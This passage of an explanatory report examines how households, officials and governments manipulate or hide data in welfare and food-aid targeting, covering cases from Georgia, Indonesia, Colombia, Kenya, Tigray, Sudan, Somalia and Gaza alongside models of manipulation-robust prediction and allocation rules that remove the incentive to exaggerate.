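Georgia's Targeted Social Assistance pays poor households a monthly sum that falls in steps as their score rises. The largest drop is at a score of 65,000, where a family of four loses about 120 lari a month. McConnell and Millán-Quijano (2024), in *Welfare Eligibility Manipulation*, studied 11,972 households with children that scored near this threshold or a lower one. Their average income was 288 lari (about $100) a month, so the drop equaled about 40 percent of that average.

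After the first interview, the distribution of scores was smooth across the 65,000 cutoff. But a household that thinks its score is wrong can ask for another interview after a year. About 10 percent of households just below the cutoff did so, compared with about 30 percent of those just above it. After the repeat interviews, the final scores clearly bunched below 65,000. Interviews ordered by the agency, for example after a birth or a death, showed no jump at the cutoff.

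Households that requested a second interview because they had scored above the cutoff were more often rural, and somewhat poorer than others with similar scores. At the second interview, they were much more likely than other re-interviewed households to report having no livestock, but their land and housing quality did not change. Households can move livestock elsewhere for a day or sell it, but they cannot move a house. Cheating was risky because interviewers used a nine-point checklist to assess whether a household's information was reliable, and households that failed lost their benefits for at least a year. Even so, almost half of the requests led to a higher payment.

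McConnell and Millán-Quijano treat a request for a new interview as a sign of manipulation, which probably overstates how much manipulation there is. If the agency wrongly scores two equally poor families, one at 65,500 and the other at 64,500, only the first has a reason to appeal. If a new interview gives it a fairer score, it moves below the line without lying, and enough such appeals would also produce a pile-up there. The missing livestock suggests that some families did hide assets, though a family that sold its cow really was poorer. McConnell and Millán-Quijano put the cost of successful requests and extra interviews at 109,000 lari a month, a quarter of what the state first paid to households just above the line. They call this a lower bound because it leaves out lost tax revenue, but it would be too high if many of the appeals were honest.

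The Indonesian government tested how people react to the questions themselves. In randomly chosen provinces, it added questions about flat-screen televisions and mobile-phone SIM cards to the census it used for targeting benefits, which covered 25 million households. *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests* (Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues, 2020) finds that households in those provinces reported owning fewer televisions in a separate survey six months later. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) gives the shortfall as 16 percent. Television sales did not change, so people seem to have kept buying televisions without reporting them. The effect later faded, and the question about SIM cards had no effect.

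Nobody had told these Indonesian households how the formula worked. Their answers to a different interviewer half a year later changed anyway, perhaps because they had inferred from the question that owning a television counted against them. But a family that hides a television changes only its own score, and only by a few points, whereas a single data-entry office in Colombia changed the scores of 45,000 people. Households acting alone also face an interviewer who can look around the room.

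### Training a model to allow for gaming

Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification, in which people change their data to get a better decision from a prediction rule. They usually treat it as a game in which the allocator first announces a rule, and people then change their data if the benefit is worth more than the effort. An allocator who understands this can choose the rule with the reaction in mind.

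Suppose a programme pays $60 to every household with a need score of 50 or more, and it costs a household $6 in time, trouble and risk to raise its score by one point. Households less than ten points below the cutoff then gain by exaggerating their need. An allocator who expects this can raise the cutoff to 60, so that only households with a true score of at least 50 will find it worthwhile to reach it. The money then goes to the right households, but those with true scores between 50 and 60 have to exaggerate to get it.

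The calculation becomes much harder with many features and different kinds of people. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) summarises early work from 2016 by Moritz Hardt and colleagues, who proved that finding a nearly optimal rule is computationally intractable in general and gave an efficient method for certain kinds of manipulation costs. That work was theoretical, and Björkegren and colleagues built a version whose costs an allocator can estimate from data.

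Their rule is linear and pays a person with features *x* the amount α + β′*x*, where α is a base amount and β holds the weight on each feature. Each person has a natural level of every feature, *n*, which is how they would behave if nobody rewarded them. Moving away from *n* costs ½(*x* − *n*)′*C*(*x* − *n*). This cost is quadratic, so each further step away costs more than the last.

*C* is the cost matrix. Its diagonal entries are the costs of changing each feature by itself, and its off-diagonal entries describe whether changing one feature makes another easier or harder to change. For example, someone who tries to get more missed calls may also send more texts asking friends to ring. Each person has their own *C*, because some people are better at gaming than others.

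A person who knows the rule changes each feature until one more step would cost as much as it earns. This gives the behaviour *n* + *C*<sup>−1</sup>β, so a feature moves more when its weight is higher and its cost lower. The allocator then chooses α and β to minimise the average of

(*y* − α − β′(*n* + *C*<sup>−1</sup>β))²,

where *y* is the payment that the person ought to get. Ordinary regression minimises the same expression without the term *C*<sup>−1</sup>β, which amounts to assuming that people will carry on as before. The robust version measures fit after people have responded to the rule, and accepts a worse fit on the original data.

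### An example with two features

Suppose an aid agency pays households according to their reported hunger and housing deprivation. It measures each in points, scaled so that the true values have a standard deviation of one point. True hunger and true housing deprivation are unrelated. The correct payment is a base amount plus $3 for each point of hunger and $2 for each point of housing deprivation. A standard model trained on honest data learns exactly these weights and makes no errors.

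Now the agency publishes the rule. Half the households never exaggerate. The other half can overstate hunger by *d* points at a cost of $0.50 × *d*², and housing deprivation at a cost of $4 × *d*², since a visitor can see the house. Hunger pays $3 a point, so they overstate it by 3 points, which earns them $9 and costs them $4.50. They overstate housing deprivation by only a quarter of a point, which earns them 50 cents. These households therefore get $9.50 too much, while the honest ones get the right amount.

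If every household exaggerated equally, the agency could subtract $9.50 from the base payment and pay everyone correctly, although the households would have wasted effort on exaggerating. This correction fails when only some households exaggerate. If half of them do, subtracting the average overpayment of $4.75 leaves the honest households underpaid by $4.75 and the others overpaid by $4.75.

The robust method reduces the weight on hunger to about $1.40 and the weight on housing to $1.75. Households now gain so little from overstating hunger that they do so by only 1.4 points. The overpayment falls to $2.34, and the agency again takes half of it off the base. The table gives the typical error in each household's payment, calculated as the square root of the average squared error.

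| Rule | Weight on hunger | Weight on housing | Typical error after people respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.00 | $2.00 | $6.72 |
| Standard, with the base lowered by $4.75 | $3.00 | $2.00 | $4.75 |
| Hunger left out | $0 | $2.00 | $3.01 |
| Robust | $1.40 | $1.75 | $2.00 |
| Robust, then retrained in the standard way | $1.92 | $1.83 | $2.33 |

The third row resembles the common practice of dropping any feature that seems easy to fake and trusting the others completely. This amounts to assuming that people can change the dropped features without effort and cannot change the others at all. In the example, an answer that half the households exaggerate still deserves some weight.

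The last row shows the danger of retraining the model once the robust rule is in use. The rule's small weight on hunger discourages most exaggeration, so the hunger answers become more reliable, and a standard model trained on the new data would give hunger a weight of $1.92. If the agency adopted that weight, people would again gain more from exaggerating, and the errors would grow. *Improving Information*, a set of slides by Frankel and Kartik on the economics of data that people can manipulate, describes the same temptation to raise the weight and gives government targeting as an example. An allocator does best by committing in advance to lower weights than the data would seem to justify afterwards. An agency that routinely retrained its model every year would break this commitment without noticing.

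Routine retraining is also a poor substitute for the robust method. In a simulation by Björkegren and colleagues with three features, a standard model had an average squared error of 0.25 on its training data and 4,198 once people changed their behaviour in response to it. Retraining on the new behaviour reduced the error to 1,491, but retraining again raised it to 4,215. After a thousand rounds, the model was still alternating between two bad rules. The robust rule had an error of about 7 from the start. The researchers chose the simulation's numbers to show how badly things can go, so the size of the gap is little guide to real programmes.

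### The experiment in Kenya

To test whether this works on real people, Björkegren and colleagues recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi with the Busara Center, a research organisation there. The participants installed an app that recorded how they used their phones, such as when they called or texted and which apps they opened, but not what they said. It imitated the lending apps popular in Kenya, where 27 percent of adults had a digital loan outstanding at the time. Those apps run a model on the borrower's phone records to decide how much to lend. The researchers couldn't legally make loans, so they paid small rewards instead.

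In some weeks participants got a flat payment whatever they did, which showed their natural behaviour. In other weeks the app offered a randomly chosen sum for a single behaviour, such as 12 shillings for every incoming call, which showed how easily people could change it. According to the 2020 version of the study, each extra US cent offered per text brought about 25 more texts a week. A cent for each person called during working hours raised the number called by only 0.5. Incoming calls and texts were harder to change than outgoing ones. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found gaming 2.5 times as easy as someone at the 10th.

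In the final weeks, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app classified them as, for example, high earners or intelligent people. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a standard model or a robust one. Some participants learned only which trait the app predicted, while others also saw the full formula and a calculator that showed what they would earn by changing their behaviour.

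The formula for income shows how the two models differ. The standard model paid 0.6 cents for each outgoing call and deducted 0.4 cents for each outgoing text, because high earners called more and texted less. Since people can easily text less, the robust model cut the penalty for texts by almost three quarters, while keeping most of the weight on calls. The figures below, from Björkegren and colleagues' 2020 version, are typical errors in dollars per weekly payment, averaged over guesses of income, intelligence and phone activity.

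| | Standard model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks without a reward for gaming | $3.70 | $3.75 |
| Reward offered, formula secret | $4.00 | $3.80 |
| Reward offered, formula disclosed | $4.93 | $4.31 |

Disclosing the formula increased the standard model's errors by 23 percent. It increased the robust model's errors by 13 percent, making them 8 percent larger than the standard model's errors when its formula was secret.

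These estimates have changed as the researchers revised their analysis. In *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2023) estimated losses of 17 percent for the standard model and 6 percent for the robust one. The October 2025 version gives 23 and 9.3 percent, with standard errors of 5.9 and 4.2 percentage points, so the true loss for the robust model could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 18 percent. The robust model has the smaller estimated loss in all three versions, but the size of its advantage remains uncertain.

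The experiment is also a weak test of poverty targeting. Phone records explained only about 2 percent of the differences in income between participants, and the typical error was about as large as the average payment of $3. The researchers therefore measured how much gaming worsens predictions that were already inaccurate. Participants in the final stage contributed only about 200 to 250 weeks of data for each combination of model and disclosure. The rewards were worth a few dollars, and families who stand to gain years of health insurance would try harder. But the researchers had coached participants on how to change their behaviour, which probably produced more gaming than a few weeks would otherwise.

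In the 2025 version, Björkegren and colleagues wrote that they knew of no other work that had built such a rule and tested it on people who were actually gaming it. One experiment with small payments in one city is an encouraging early result, but it does not justify using the method to allocate food or health insurance without a trial on the programme's own applicants.

### Where the method could fail

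To use the method, an allocator has to know how hard it is for people to change each answer. The researchers in Kenya paid people to game one behaviour at a time, which an aid agency could hardly do with questions about hunger. Asking people how hard each change would be is cheaper. The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) describes a survey that did this with hypothetical questions. The answers suggested that making an extra call was about 1.4 times as hard as sending an extra text, whereas the experiment's estimate was about 14 times. A robust rule built on the survey's estimates still did fairly well. For income, the researchers' model predicted a typical error after disclosure of $3.88 for the standard rule, $3.64 for a robust rule using the survey's estimates and $3.59 for one using the experiment's. For intelligence, the three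 errors were practically the same.

The difficulty of exaggerating can also change after the allocator has measured it. If a broker starts teaching families what to say, or a language model writes their answers, exaggeration becomes easier and the weights are out of date.

The cost of exaggerating also differs between richer and poorer people. In the programme that pays $60 at a score of 50, suppose that comfortable households, who can read the forms and know the interviewer, can raise their score for $6 a point, while poor households pay $30 a point. Comfortable households will then exaggerate by up to ten points and poor households by up to two. If the allocator raises the cutoff to 55, comfortable households can get in with a true score of 45, while poor households need a true score of 53. Lily Hu and colleagues found in 2019 that, when one group faces higher costs, the allocator's best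 rule wrongly admits some of the advantaged group and wrongly rejects some of the disadvantaged one. Raising the cutoff to keep out exaggerators also makes it harder for poor families who are honest or bad at exaggerating to get in.

Allowing some gaming can improve targeting when needier people find gaming easier or want the money more, because the effort then signals need. In Georgia, the households that asked for new interviews were somewhat poorer than others with similar scores, so some of the money that McConnell and Millán-Quijano count as a cost of manipulation went to families with a better claim to it.

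A more serious weakness for aid programmes is that the method assumes people change their own data. The family in the Colombian example cannot disguise its cement floor, so a robust rule based on what families can do would put a lot of weight on floors. But a clerk can change the recorded floor as easily as the recorded income. Suppose that in the two-feature example half the households had the help of a clerk, who could change either answer at a tenth of what it costs a family to exaggerate its hunger. The best rule would then pay only 33 cents for each point of hunger and 22 cents for each point of housing deprivation. Its typical error would be $3.30, only slightly better than the $3.61 from paying every household the same amount. When an intermediary controls every answer, reweighting the answers cannot make the score accurate, and the allocator needs information that the intermediary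 does not control.

Colombia also used a cutoff, so only families near it gained from a false answer, and an official who knew the formula could identify those families. In their Kenyan field experiment, Björkegren and colleagues tested only linear rules, under which payments rise gradually. The 2023 version of their study extends the method to decision trees, which have cutoffs.

### Should the rule be public?

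The strongest evidence for secrecy is the timing in Colombia, where the break appeared only after officials learned the formula. The Kenyan experiment also gives some evidence for it. Participants who knew only that the app was looking for high earners often guessed wrong about what it rewarded. On average they placed fewer calls and sent more texts, the reverse of what the formula rewarded, although these changes were too noisy to be certain. Colombia's government responded to the manipulation by writing a new questionnaire and keeping the new formula secret for its second poverty census, which began in 2003. It also restricted interviews and the award of benefits before elections in some municipalities.

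However, the Colombian officials who got the pamphlet explaining the formula were the people who recorded the data, so this case gives little evidence of what would have happened if the government had told everyone. Public scrutiny may even have reduced manipulation a little. In the web appendix, Camacho and Conover found a smaller break at 47 in municipalities with more community organisations or more newspaper readers. The differences were only about 0.03 to 0.07 of a standard deviation, and these municipalities may differ from others in many ways.

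Scoring formulas are also hard to keep secret. Thousands of interviewers and clerks see the questions, and anyone who can apply more than once can learn from the results. Camacho and Conover cite a 2008 study by Martha Bottia and colleagues that documented manipulation by individuals in the second Colombian census, which used a secret formula. In Georgia, even McConnell and Millán-Quijano, who had every household's answers, did not have the formula's weights. Families still got below 65,000, because they needed only a second interview and a reason to report fewer animals. Björkegren and colleagues retell a Bloomberg story about a man who studied an African phone lender's decisions for months with 30 SIM cards, worked out its formula and took $30,000 in one day.

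A secret formula also favours people with connections. The mayor's supporters may find out what counts, while a family that knows nobody in the town hall has no idea. A rejected family can't challenge the decision if it doesn't know what it was based on. In the European Union, people have a legal right to "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions about them.

The Kenyan results suggest that an allocator can choose a model without settling this argument. In weeks without a reward for gaming, the robust model's typical error was only five cents larger than the standard model's, and it did slightly better than the standard model when participants had a reason to game a secret formula. The robust model therefore protects against a leak with little loss of accuracy. An agency that wants to keep its weights secret should choose them as if they were public, and should expect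 the secret to last at most one or two rounds of registration.

Publishing the questions and showing each family its own recorded answers is easier to defend than publishing the exact weights. A family whose brick house is recorded as a mansion could then have the error corrected. But showing families their records would not have exposed the Colombian clerks, because a family that has health insurance only because it is falsely recorded as having a dirt floor has good reason not to report the error.

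## Who hides need, and who makes false claims of diversion?

Most of the people in the cases so far gained by making need look greater than it was. A government at war may want need to look smaller, because a famine on its territory brings blame and pressure to let aid convoys through to areas its enemy holds. Local leaders hide need when they strike eligible people off a list, and a government or an armed group can hide the hunger of a whole region by keeping surveyors out.

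### How the IPC reaches a famine finding

The finding that such governments fear is famine, the top phase of the IPC scale that WFP uses to choose areas. IPC is also the name of the partnership that runs the scale. Under the definition in IPC (2024), an area is in famine when it passes three thresholds:

- At least 20 percent of households have an extreme lack of food.
- At least 30 percent of children under five are acutely malnourished.
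- At least two people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation, or from malnutrition combined with disease. For young children the threshold is four in 10,000.

In a camp of 500,000 people, the third threshold means 100 deaths a day. Surveyors usually have to estimate the death rate by asking families who has died recently. If they ask 500 families of six about the past 90 days, the answers cover 270,000 person-days, and the threshold corresponds to 54 deaths. Suppose families leave out a quarter of those deaths to keep the dead people's rations. The measured rate then drops to 1.5 deaths per 10,000 people a day, below the threshold of 2, so the unreported deaths that lengthen the beneficiary list can also help to hide a famine.

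Analysts can classify a famine "with solid evidence" if they have clear evidence on all three measures. With clear evidence on only two, they can still classify a famine "with reasonable evidence" if they judge that the area has probably passed the third threshold. An authority therefore cannot block the finding by preventing only the counting of deaths, but it usually can if it also keeps out the teams who measure children.

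The analysis begins in each country with a technical working group, which the national government usually heads, according to Reuters' *Global hunger monitor says famine in war-torn Sudan is spreading*. If the group finds a famine, or its members cannot agree on whether there is one, the case goes to the Famine Review Committee. The committee has four to six independent experts and typically takes two to three weeks, according to *The Famine Review Process and Famine Review Committee (FRC)* (2024), a guide by the US-funded hunger monitor FEWS NET. It sends its conclusions to the government and to the working group, which can adjust its final analysis.

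This lets a government interfere by refusing travel permits to surveyors, suspending the working group, leaving data out of the analysis or ending its cooperation altogether. Armed groups can also refuse permits in any area they hold. Jeremy Konyndyk, a former head of US foreign disaster assistance, told Reuters that the system unintentionally lets either side in a war block a famine declaration.

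### Tigray, 2021

War between Ethiopia's government and the Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF), the party that had run Tigray, began in November 2020. In May 2021, 40 analysts, including some from the Ethiopian government, estimated that 353,000 people in Tigray were in phase 5, the most anywhere since Somalia's 2011 famine. IPC's *5.5 million people in Tigray and neighbouring zones of Afar and Amhara* (2021) puts no more than 10 percent of the people in any one area in that phase, half the famine threshold. The IPC calls phase 5 "catastrophe" when households are in it but their area is not in famine.

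The analysts had little evidence and relied on phone interviews and on what newly displaced people said about the places they had fled. The phone survey over-represented people with working mobile phones and places along the main road, so it probably understated hunger, though a fasting period just before the interviews may have raised the estimate. Health workers who measured children's upper arms in some of the worst-affected communities found 20 to 34 percent malnourished, but these communities were not a representative sample. The analysts left out western Tigray because they had no data, a gap that WFP's *New Report Confirms 350,000 People in Tigray Region of Ethiopia Facing Famine* (2021) called "deeply worrying".

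The Ethiopian government did not endorse the analysis. "We don't have any food shortage," said Mitiku Kassa, the head of its disaster commission (CGTN, 2021). He also argued that more than 90 percent of people had already received aid and that TPLF forces were attacking food trucks (People and Power). The IPC's figures are hard to reconcile with the 90 percent claim. From January to April, food aid reached an average of 37 percent of the population, with rations that covered about two thirds of a person's energy needs. Access improved in May, so Mitiku may have been referring to newer deliveries, but the analysts had already allowed for more aid when they forecast that the number of people in phase 5 would rise to about 400,000.

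The Famine Review Committee accepted that forecast but concluded that the data did not support a famine classification. *Why the UN refused to declare a famine in Tigray* (Plaut, 2025) quotes this finding and the committee's warning of a medium to high risk of famine in three of the four scenarios it considered. Reuters reported that the government, displeased by the estimate of about 350,000 people in phase 5, stopped working with the IPC.

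Mark Lowcock, who headed the UN's humanitarian office until June 2021, later said that the authorities had blocked a famine declaration (Devex's *Ethiopian government blocked Tigray famine declaration*). His account is compatible with the committee's, because the committee could judge only the data it had, and the government had a great deal of control over what anyone could collect. In November 2021, WFP interviewed more than 980 families and estimated that 37 percent of people in Tigray, outside the west, were severely short of food (WFP USA's *Severe Hunger Tightens Grip on Northern Ethiopia*). That category combines the IPC's phases 4 and 5, so the survey could not show whether there had been a famine.

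### Sudan, from 2024 to 2026

Sudan's army-backed government has been fighting the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group, since April 2023. In July 2024 the Famine Review Committee found famine in Zamzam, a large camp for displaced people near the city of El Fasher in Darfur. Reuters found that government obstruction had delayed the finding by months. In October the government, which headed the working group, temporarily halted its analysis. When the group resumed, it did not acknowledge famine, and the committee said the group had excluded key malnutrition data.

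In December 2024, just before the committee published its next report, the government withdrew from the IPC (Reuters' *Sudan drops out of hunger-monitor system on eve of famine report*). In its letter, the government argued that the growing season had been successful, that the IPC could not reliably collect data in RSF territory and that the coming report lacked updated malnutrition figures. It also accused the IPC of "issuing unreliable reports that undermine Sudan's sovereignty and dignity" (Reuters, quoted in Common Dreams).

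The complaints about data had some basis. Reuters' *A Fatal Delay* reports that fighting and military checkpoints made many areas impossible to survey, and that some of the data collected fell short of the IPC's standards. But the government's own working group had left out malnutrition data, so the government was poorly placed to complain that such data were missing. The harvest argument is weaker still, because a good national harvest does little for people in a besieged camp who can neither farm nor reach a market.

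The committee published its report anyway. It found famine in five areas and expected famine to spread to another five by May 2025, RTÉ reported. Dabanga's *Famine declared in five areas of Sudan as govt withdraws from IPC* lists El Fasher among the areas where famine was expected, and reports a total of at least 638,000 people in phase 5.

The IPC lost a partner in the withdrawal but continued to classify Sudan. It announced a new famine finding in November 2025, according to NPR's *A declaration of famine is rare* (2025), and a map in The Guardian's *How a hunger crisis gripped Sudan* (2026) shows famine in El Fasher and in Kadugli, a city in the south. The May 2026 analysis put 19.5 million people, two in five Sudanese, in phase 3 or worse (WFP's *Risk of Famine persists*, 2026) and named 14 hotspots at risk of famine.

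In October 2026 the IPC warned that conditions were getting worse. Surveyors had found acute malnutrition in 38 and 30.8 percent of children in two South Darfur camps, according to allAfrica's *Drought and War Push Darfur and Kordofan Towards Famine* (2026). Both figures exceed the famine threshold for malnutrition, but a famine finding also needs evidence on food and deaths. IPC's *New evidence reveals rapidly worsening conditions across Greater Darfur and Kordofan* (2026) attributes the slow response to insecurity, restricted access in Kordofan and a lack of money.

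It is unclear whether the government has formally rejoined the IPC. In November 2026 the Sudanese politician Yasir Arman accused both warring sides of hiding an imminent famine (Ncube, 2026, *Sudan Leader Claims War Sides Hide Famine*).

Some parties that control the data exaggerate hunger instead of hiding it. Reuters found that Houthi rebels in Yemen had commandeered the IPC's research and overstated a food crisis to try to get more aid. Whether a party exaggerates or hides hunger probably depends on whether it expects to control the food that a famine finding would bring. A famine finding mostly embarrasses a government if the food would go to people under an enemy's rule.

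### Missing data is not random

Statisticians call data "missing at random" if the chance that a value is missing does not depend on the value itself, after accounting for what is known about the place. Many common methods of filling gaps assume this. The assumption fails when an army closes the roads to a town, because the closure both starves the town and keeps surveyors out.

Suppose an allocator has 1,000 tonnes of food for five districts of 100,000 people each, and divides it in proportion to the number of hungry people. Four districts report that 20, 30, 30 and 40 percent of their people are hungry. The fifth is under siege and reports nothing, though 70 percent of its people are hungry. A model that fills the gap with the average of the other four enters 30 percent.

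| | Model's figure for the besieged district | Its share | Food per hungry person there | Food per hungry person elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap filled with the average | 30% | 200 tonnes | 2.9 kg | 6.7 kg |
| True figure known | 70% | 368 tonnes | 5.3 kg | 5.3 kg |

The besieging army has cut the district's food by almost half without forging any data. If the model had treated the district's missing data as zero hunger, the district would have received no food. An honest summary would put the region's hunger rate between 24 and 44 percent. Four fifths of the region's people live in districts where an average of 30 percent are hungry, so the regional rate would be 24 percent if nobody in the fifth district were hungry and 44 percent if everybody were.

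More complex models have a version of the same problem. A forecast like WFP's learns how rainfall, prices and fighting relate to hunger in places interviewers could reach, and its errors were already larger where it had no past survey figure. A besieged city may be unlike any place in the training data. Researchers quoted in The Standard's *How Ethiopia used starvation as a weapon against Tigray* describe the result in Tigray: "The absence of data was treated as an absence of suffering."

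Leaving countries out also distorts global hunger totals. The Eastleigh Voice's *Ethiopia excluded from global food crisis report despite ongoing humanitarian food needs* quotes a warning that the lower count of hungry people worldwide in 2025 "mainly reflects a reduction in the number of countries covered". Ethiopia was left out, though FEWS NET expected 15 to 15.9 million people there to need urgent food aid by July 2026.

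A model should therefore record why a figure is missing. A refused permit in a war zone is evidence of danger, but a broken phone mast in a peaceful district is weak evidence of anything. Some places with no data may be empty because everyone has fled. An allocator that always treated missing data as a sign of severe need would also give an authority like the Houthis a reason to expel surveyors and collect the food. It is safer to look for evidence the authority does not control, such as satellite images or interviews with people who have got out, which the analysts used for Tigray.

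### The Mogadishu warehouse

An allegation of diversion can also change who gets food, because donors may stop sending it. Like a headcount, an allegation can be wrong, and the person making it may have something to gain. When famine struck Somalia in 2011, reports circulated that more than half of WFP's food aid there had been diverted. WFP acknowledged the risk but doubted the scale, and some key donors still left the country's pooled aid fund, according to U4.

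In January 2026 the United States and Somalia disputed what had happened to a much smaller quantity, the 75 or 76 tonnes of food in a WFP warehouse at Mogadishu's port. The food was for malnourished young children and for pregnant and breastfeeding women. The US embassy reported in a cable dated 6 January that port authorities had demolished the warehouse three days earlier without telling donor countries, and that the demolition had "likely" destroyed the food (Dawan Africa's *US halts aid to Somalia over demolished WFP warehouse in Mogadishu* (2026)). On 7 January the State Department suspended all assistance to Somalia's federal government and accused officials of destroying the warehouse and illegally seizing the food. The same food could not have been both destroyed in the demolition and seized, so at least one of these accounts was wrong.

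Somalia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) replied that the food was still in WFP's custody and that work to expand the port had not affected it. WFP confirmed that port authorities had demolished the warehouse, then said the next day that it had retrieved 75 tonnes (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Somalia denies U.S. allegation that it destroyed food aid warehouse*, 2026). The New Arab's *Somalia, US relations hit low point as Washington suspends aid* reports that Reuters saw two documents. One shows that the ports ministry told WFP in November to leave by 31 December. The other, a handover note dated 7 January, records that WFP took back food that had been moved to another warehouse, subject to a laboratory test of whether it was fit to eat.

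On 27 January the Somali government accepted responsibility and expressed regret. The foreign ministry's *Federal Government of Somalia Clarifies Status of WFP Commodities at Mogadishu Port* (2026) confirms that all the food "removed from a warehouse" had gone back to WFP, which contradicts the ministry's earlier claim that the food had never left WFP's custody. The next day the United States announced it would resume WFP food distribution while still reviewing its wider aid to Somalia (AP's *US resumes Somalia food aid after row over seized supplies*).

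The Americans were right about the demolition, and the Somali denial was misleading. But WFP got the food back, and no public evidence shows that anyone sold it or gave it to the wrong people. Both governments had reasons to slant their accounts. Somalia wanted to keep its aid, and the Trump administration was already citing fraud cases in Minnesota in its campaign against Somali immigration. The suspension was out of proportion to the food at stake in the warehouse, in a country where 4.4 million people faced crisis levels of hunger.

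### Theft of aid in Gaza

In 2025 Israel said that Hamas, the armed group that ruled Gaza, was stealing aid on a large scale. Israel used this claim to justify shifting distribution from the UN to the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation, a new US-backed organisation. That July, the Israeli military told Reuters that, according to its intelligence, Hamas had placed its men on aid trucks and diverted up to 25 percent of supplies to its fighters or for sale.

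However, an internal USAID analysis, which Reuters reported in the same article, found no reports alleging that Hamas had benefited from 156 incidents in which the agency's partners reported the theft or loss of US-funded supplies between October 2023 and May 2025. It attributed 44 of the incidents directly or indirectly to Israeli military action. The State Department rejected the analysis, saying that videos showed Hamas looting aid and accusing aid groups of covering up corruption. The New York Times reported that month that senior Israeli military officials had no proof that Hamas systematically stole from the UN, the largest supplier, although they said it had stolen from some smaller organisations.

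The absence of reports naming Hamas is some evidence that it was not behind a large share of the thefts. If Hamas was behind half of the 156 incidents, and partners recognised and reported this only one time in 20, the chance of no report at all would be about 2 percent. But if partners never dared to name Hamas, because they feared reprisals or the loss of American funding, the absence would not be evidence either way. The analysis also covered only US-funded goods, and officials noted that they could not vet recipients. The Israeli figure may cover more kinds of diversion, but outsiders cannot check the intelligence behind it. On the public evidence, Hamas probably took some aid, but the claim that it systematically robbed the UN is poorly supported.

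UN tracking in the summer of 2025 showed that hungry crowds or armed men emptied most of its trucks in Gaza before they reached their destination. A model given only data on missing cargo could not distinguish these causes, though they call for different responses. More food would make desperate crowds less likely to stop the trucks, but it might give an organised gang more to steal.

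## When does misreporting pay, and what must an allocator defend against?

Suppose three districts each need 40,000 rations, and an aid agency has 60,000 to divide in proportion to reported need. If all three report honestly, each gets 20,000. If one district claims 80,000, it gets half the supply, or 30,000 rations, and the other two get 15,000 each. They now have a reason to inflate their own claims, and once all three claim 80,000, each is back at 20,000. Nobody has gained, and the agency can no longer tell real need from exaggeration, because a district whose need had really doubled would report the same number as its neighbours.

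The districts have no reason to stop at doubling. If two of them claim 40,000 each, the third can get all the rations it needs by claiming 160,000, which leaves the others with 10,000 each. Every district wants two thirds of the supply, so at least one of them always does better by claiming more. Lariviere and Cachon (1999), in *An Equilibrium Analysis of Linear, Proportional and Uniform Allocation of Scarce Capacity*, found the same problem among shops that order scarce goods from one supplier. Under a proportional rule there may be no Nash equilibrium, meaning that whatever the shops order, at least one would want to change its order. A shop can then justify any order above its real need.

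### How shortages distort orders

Claimants exaggerate less when they might get stuck with a surplus. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997), in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*, modelled shops that order a product before anyone knows how much the factory will make. If output falls short, the factory divides it in proportion to orders, so larger orders get larger shares. If output is high, each shop receives everything it ordered and has to store the goods it cannot sell. In equilibrium, the shops order more than they would if supply were unlimited, but the risk of unsold stock limits the excess. A camp manager risks much less by overclaiming, because surplus food is easy to sell.

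Lee and colleagues concluded that such orders have "little or even negative" value as information. They can mislead because shops inflate them only when they expect a shortage. A modest rise in sales then produces a much larger jump in orders, which the factory may mistake for a surge in demand. The exaggeration also grows along the supply chain, because shops inflate their orders to wholesalers, who inflate theirs to the factory. If a village, a district and a region each add 20 percent to the number of hungry people before passing it on, 10,000 people become 17,280 in the report that reaches the capital.

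One business remedy is to ignore orders during a shortage and divide goods by past sales, as General Motors did with its dealers. A dealer's past sales are fairly hard to fake because customers had to pay for the cars. Past distributions of free food are much weaker evidence, because an agency that used them would keep sending extra food to the districts that had inflated their lists most.

### When a false registration pays

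The districts in the example risk nothing by exaggerating, but a person who registers a false name may get caught. Let *v* be the value of the false registration, *p* the probability that the agency detects it, and *F* the penalty. Someone who escapes detection gains *v*, and someone who is caught gets no ration and pays *F*. The expected gain is therefore

(1 − *p*)*v* − *pF*,

which is positive when

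*p* < *v* / (*v* + *F*).

If the ration is worth $100 and the penalty is $400, a false registration pays as long as the chance of detection is below 20 percent. If there is no penalty, it pays at any chance below 100 percent, because the worst outcome is not getting the extra ration. Officials whom nobody can punish are in this position. In Uganda, for instance, the inflated refugee numbers never appeared in investigators' case files, so the expected penalty for inflating them was probably close to zero.

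*F* must be the average penalty a detected cheat can expect, which may be far below the official one. If only one in ten people caught pays the $400, *F* is $40, and cheating pays at any chance of detection below 71 percent. Late detection also weakens deterrence. Someone who has already sold the food when the agency finds the false name keeps the $100, so cheating pays when *p* is below *v*/*F*, or 25 percent in the example. If detection comes that late and the penalty is smaller than the value of the food, even certain detection will not deter anyone.

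Raising the penalty also raises the bribe that an inspector can demand. Someone caught misreporting would lose the $100 ration and pay the $400 fine, so paying any bribe under $500 would save them money. With a $2,000 fine, the inspector could demand almost $2,100. Heavy penalties therefore work best where a second inspector may recheck the first one's findings.

An intermediary can also choose how many false names to add. Suppose a camp manager adds false names, or ghosts, worth $100 each, and the agency checks each name with a probability of 1 percent. If it finds one ghost, it removes them all and fines the manager $400. A single ghost has an expected gain of $95. The expected gain peaks at about $3,400 with about 95 ghosts, even though the chance of getting caught is then above 60 percent. Beyond that, each additional ghost lowers the expected gain. These light checks therefore limit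 the size of the fraud but don't prevent it. To make even one ghost unprofitable at this rate, the fine would have to exceed $9,900. An agency can often detect more fraud for the same money by choosing which names to check instead of picking them at random.

### Rules that make exaggeration useless

An allocator can also choose a rule under which claimants gain nothing by exaggerating their needs. Under the uniform rule, each claimant gets the smaller of its claim and a common ceiling, which the allocator sets at the level that uses up the supply. In the opening example the ceiling is 20,000 rations, so a district that claims 80,000 still gets 20,000. A claimant below the ceiling already gets everything it wants, and one above it cannot raise its share by asking for more. Lariviere and Cachon proved that when shops order under this rule, the only equilibrium is for each to order what it needs.

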